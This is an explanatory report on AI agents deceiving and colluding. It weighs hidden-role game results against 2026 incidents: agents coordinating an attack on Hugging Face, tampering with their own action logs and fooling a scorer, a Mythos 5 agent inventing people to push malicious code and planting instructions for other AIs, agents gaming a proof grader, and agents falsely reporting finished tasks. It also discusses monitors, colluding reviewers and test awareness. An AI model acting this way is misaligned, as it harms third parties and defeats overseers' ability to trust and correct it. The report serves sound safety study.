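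To show that agents tend to deceive, researchers have to test them in different situations without telling them to lie. GPT-5.6 Sol usually deceived in Four Bridges, but it stopped when the other players knew that one of them was informed. Each result describes the model's behavior in one situation, not its general tendency to deceive, and applies to deployed agents only as far as their situation is similar.

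A rate also depends on how often each situation arises:

rate in use = Σ *f*<sub>s</sub> × *p*<sub>s</sub>

Here *f*<sub>s</sub> is the share of an agent's tasks that put it in situation *s*, and *p*<sub>s</sub> is the chance that it deceives someone there. Simulations can estimate *p*<sub>s</sub> for the situations they stage, but estimating *f*<sub>s</sub> requires records of real use. Suppose an agent lies in half of the tasks it cannot complete honestly and in one in 1,000 of the others. It then lies in about 10% of all tasks if it cannot complete a fifth of them honestly, but in 0.15% if it cannot complete one in 1,000 honestly.

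The software around a model can also change how likely it is to behave badly in a given situation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure on that evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

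Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. If agents tell no lies in 100 independent games, they could still be lying in up to 3% of games, since agents with that rate would get through 100 games without lying about one time in 20. At the same rate, agents that complete a million tasks a day would lie in 30,000 of them.

### How games differ from real work

Seven conditions common in the games are less common in real work, and they bias the results in different directions.

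Agents assigned the role of Werewolf have to mislead others to win, so they lie more often in the game than they would by choice. Accusations are also right more often in the game than they would be among mostly honest agents. Suppose a listener accuses 60% of liars and 20% of honest agents. Half of its accusations would be right in a game with two Werewolves among eight players, but only about 3% would be right if one agent in 100 were a liar.

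Copies of one model probably coordinate more easily than different models do, so simulations that use only copies of one model are likely to overstate collusion between agents from different companies. They overstate it less for agents from the same company, which are often copies themselves. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of a single model. They often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were so alike.

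Players in hidden-role games usually have to accuse someone. A deployed agent can ask for proof or turn down a deal instead, so it would probably accuse honest peers less often than players do. But an upcoming vote also reminds players to look for liars, and some models, such as GPT-3.5, catch few lies without a reminder, so deployed agents may miss more lies than players do.

A Villager cannot look up what another player did last night, while a working agent can often open the file or rerun the test. The games therefore understate how many lies agents could catch if they made such checks. Suppose an agent spots half of all lies from the words alone, and also checks one claim in five, chosen at random, against a record that exposes any lie. It would catch 60% of lies.

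Players in most games have no reputation to lose after the last vote. We would expect an agent to lie less than in the games if future partners could see its record. Few agents have such a record today, so the games probably overstate lying by deployed agents only slightly for this reason. The overstatement could stay small even if such records become common, because agents in the experiment by Bhandary and colleagues made about as many false announcements whether or not their neighbours could see how truthful they had been.

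An agent in a game cannot consult a person, so games probably overstate how far agents would go when an honest approach fails. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes agents that kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, including one that had been told to act on its own. But consulting a person is a safeguard only if agents do it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face never contacted anyone.

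**Suspicion of a test** could bias results in either direction, as with Four Bridges. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model did not necessarily believe it was being tested, but the remaining 4% of cases give researchers little to compare the others with.

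Nobody has measured most of these errors, so there is no simple way to turn a game result into a forecast about deployed agents. Events outside games provide a partial check.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the ExploitGym evaluation, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained deep access to its systems.

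These counts come from two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards. As Anderson notes, it had disabled monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

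The tasks also made agents more likely to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the attackers were looking for information about the automated scorer. METR used a language model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help their peers.

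The agents mostly cooperated where they should not have. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and shared what they found, often with no benefit to their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs. METR noticed no agents free-riding by taking others' results without contributing.

METR found little sign of agents lying to each other, although it mostly looked for agents deceiving people and automated checks. One agent accidentally posted under another's name, which set off an unwanted action. Others expressed concern about impostors, and at least 19 agents began digitally signing messages to prove who had written them. One of these agents acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

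This is weak evidence that agents are honest with each other when their interests conflict. The agents had different tasks, but unlike in Werewolf, where a Werewolf and a Villager cannot both win, one agent's success did not make another's less likely, so they had little reason to lie.

The agents' most wasteful mistake came from a false belief rather than a lie. They soon worked out the hidden strings by a shortcut, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer found that way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to get around a safeguard that did not exist. Agents even persuaded others to sacrifice their runs by arguing that those runs' scores were already lost. Better lie detection would not have helped, because the agents spreading this belief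 held it themselves.

Many agents tried to deceive the automated scorer. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering targeted only the scorer, not people. A few agents were also deceptive toward people, giving innocent-sounding descriptions to malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face.

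Peers strongly influenced the agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

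Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one.

The incident shows that agents can organise on a large scale without permission. It is also some evidence that they tend to do so, because OpenAI had seen similar message boards during training since May. The company believes the behaviour grew out of training models to work in teams. The incident does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because most of the agents that found the message board were stuck on impossible tasks and the usual safeguards were missing.

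### A test that reached real people

Later that month, agents in a test at the UK institute tried to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

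Mythos 5 agents also cooperated across runs that should have been separate. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. AISI does not describe these agents as lying to each other, but one tried to mislead agents outside the test by planting malicious instructions where it expected other people's AI systems to read and follow them.

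Nobody had told the agents to deceive. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it had not told them to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

The counts imply that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included such actions, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% figure does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would deceive people at work. Even within the test, the runs were not independent, because most of the behaviour came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents built on what earlier ones had left.

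AISI could not tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

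These replications strengthen the case that models tend to behave this way, at least under similar conditions. They also make it harder to dismiss bad behaviour in games as harmless role-play. If a model can convince itself that real people are fictional, an agent that deceives because it thinks it is in a game may also deceive outside a game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it suspects it is in a simulation.

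Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. If it was awareness, the improvement might not carry over to real use.

### A swarm that exposed its own cheats

Some agents in a Google DeepMind experiment objected to their peers' misconduct. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro that had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a form a computer could check. The six DeepMind researchers set out to study how a large group collaborates, not to test for cheating.

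The agents could post on a public board, message each other directly and read a shared library. Whenever the automated grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating and warned that the researchers would detect it, but only the grader enforced the rule.

In the first hour, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off an unproved conjecture as proved. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. About 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter objected by auditing proofs, boycotting the work or filing complaints.

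The cheating agents deceived the grader, and through it potentially the researchers, but they did not hide the trick from their peers. The trick spread through a library where other agents could also find the evidence to expose it. They could inspect a suspicious proof without judging whether its author sounded honest.

The quarter of agents that objected is therefore encouraging evidence of what agents do when they can check each other's work, but little evidence of whether they can spot a liar in conversation. At least 60 or so agents apparently neither cheated nor objected. Some may have noticed the cheating and kept quiet, while others may never have looked.

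Several differences could explain why DeepMind's agents spoke up while no agent at Hugging Face alerted a person. DeepMind's agents had permission to communicate, explicit instructions against cheating and ordinary channels for complaints, and they ran on a different model. An experiment that changed these conditions one at a time could show which of them led agents to speak up.

### Two weeks in a live laboratory

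*Agents of Chaos* comes closer to everyday use. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and broad control of the virtual machines they ran on. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them, often by impersonation or manipulation.

The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret from Ash's owner, and later to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher twice approved a drastic alternative, it reset its email account and lost access to its mail.

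Several agents also reported that they had completed a task when the computer's records showed they had not. Under the belief definition, these reports count as deception only if the agent believed they were false, which the records alone cannot show. The difference matters for judging the agent's intentions, but an honest mistake harms a colleague who relies on the report as much as a lie does.

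Most of the deliberate deception came from people, and the agents were often bad at identifying who was speaking to them and what authority the speaker had. This supports Anthropic's view that models have too little practice with dishonest sources, but it does not show how well models lie.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur, not to estimate how common they are. They also set aside the agent software's warning not to let untrusted people contact an agent directly. An owner who follows the warning should see fewer failures, but strangers will still contact an agent that answers public email.

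### Using agents to check agents

None of these four cases measured both how well agents lie to each other and how well they catch those lies, so the cases neither confirm nor refute the detection gap. The agents' main failures were following peers too readily, accepting claims without checking them and staying silent about misconduct, all of which an agent could do even if it were excellent at judging lies.

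These failures matter because companies already rely on agents as monitors. AISI says it is typical for one frontier agent to review the actions and reasoning of another. Such a monitor is much better placed to detect lies than a Villager in Werewolf, because it can read the other agent's private reasoning and compare it with a full record of actions. Poor lie detection between players therefore does not imply that monitors will fail.

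OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is a strong result, but OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find, and it had improved its monitoring for these behaviours during the investigation. The rate of false alarms also matters, because a monitor that flagged everything would have given the same early warning.

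The transcripts in METR's own investigation were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One described an attacker's malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. A second reviewing agent flagged the first's description as a possible overstatement of the problem because the attacker had approval from its peers.

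METR saw no sign that its reviewers were lying but could not rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used as a reviewer, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR worried that reading the transcripts might make a reviewer more inclined to collude. Even an honest reviewer could mislead investigators by accepting bad excuses.

The invalid reasoning in the replications of AISI's test creates a similar problem. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a confident statement that the targets are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. Separately, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in frontier models, some faster than the researchers expected.

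Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch, because copies of a model may fail in the same ways. The same reasoning applies to using several monitors. If two monitors each miss 20% of incidents and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of incidents, compared with 20% if they are copies that miss the same ones. Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same text.

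Anderson also doubts that adding another model as a judge during training would solve the problem. If bad behaviour still earns a high reward, training may teach agents to hide it better or to collude with the judge.

Monitors can sometimes detect a problem without deciding whether an agent is lying. The first warning at AISI was unusual network traffic, and at OpenAI it was unusual activity involving login credentials. Both alerts were based on the agents' actions, so the agents could not have removed them with persuasive messages or with reasoning that was sincere but mistaken. Agents that check other agents could use the same kind of evidence, as long as the agents under review cannot alter the records.
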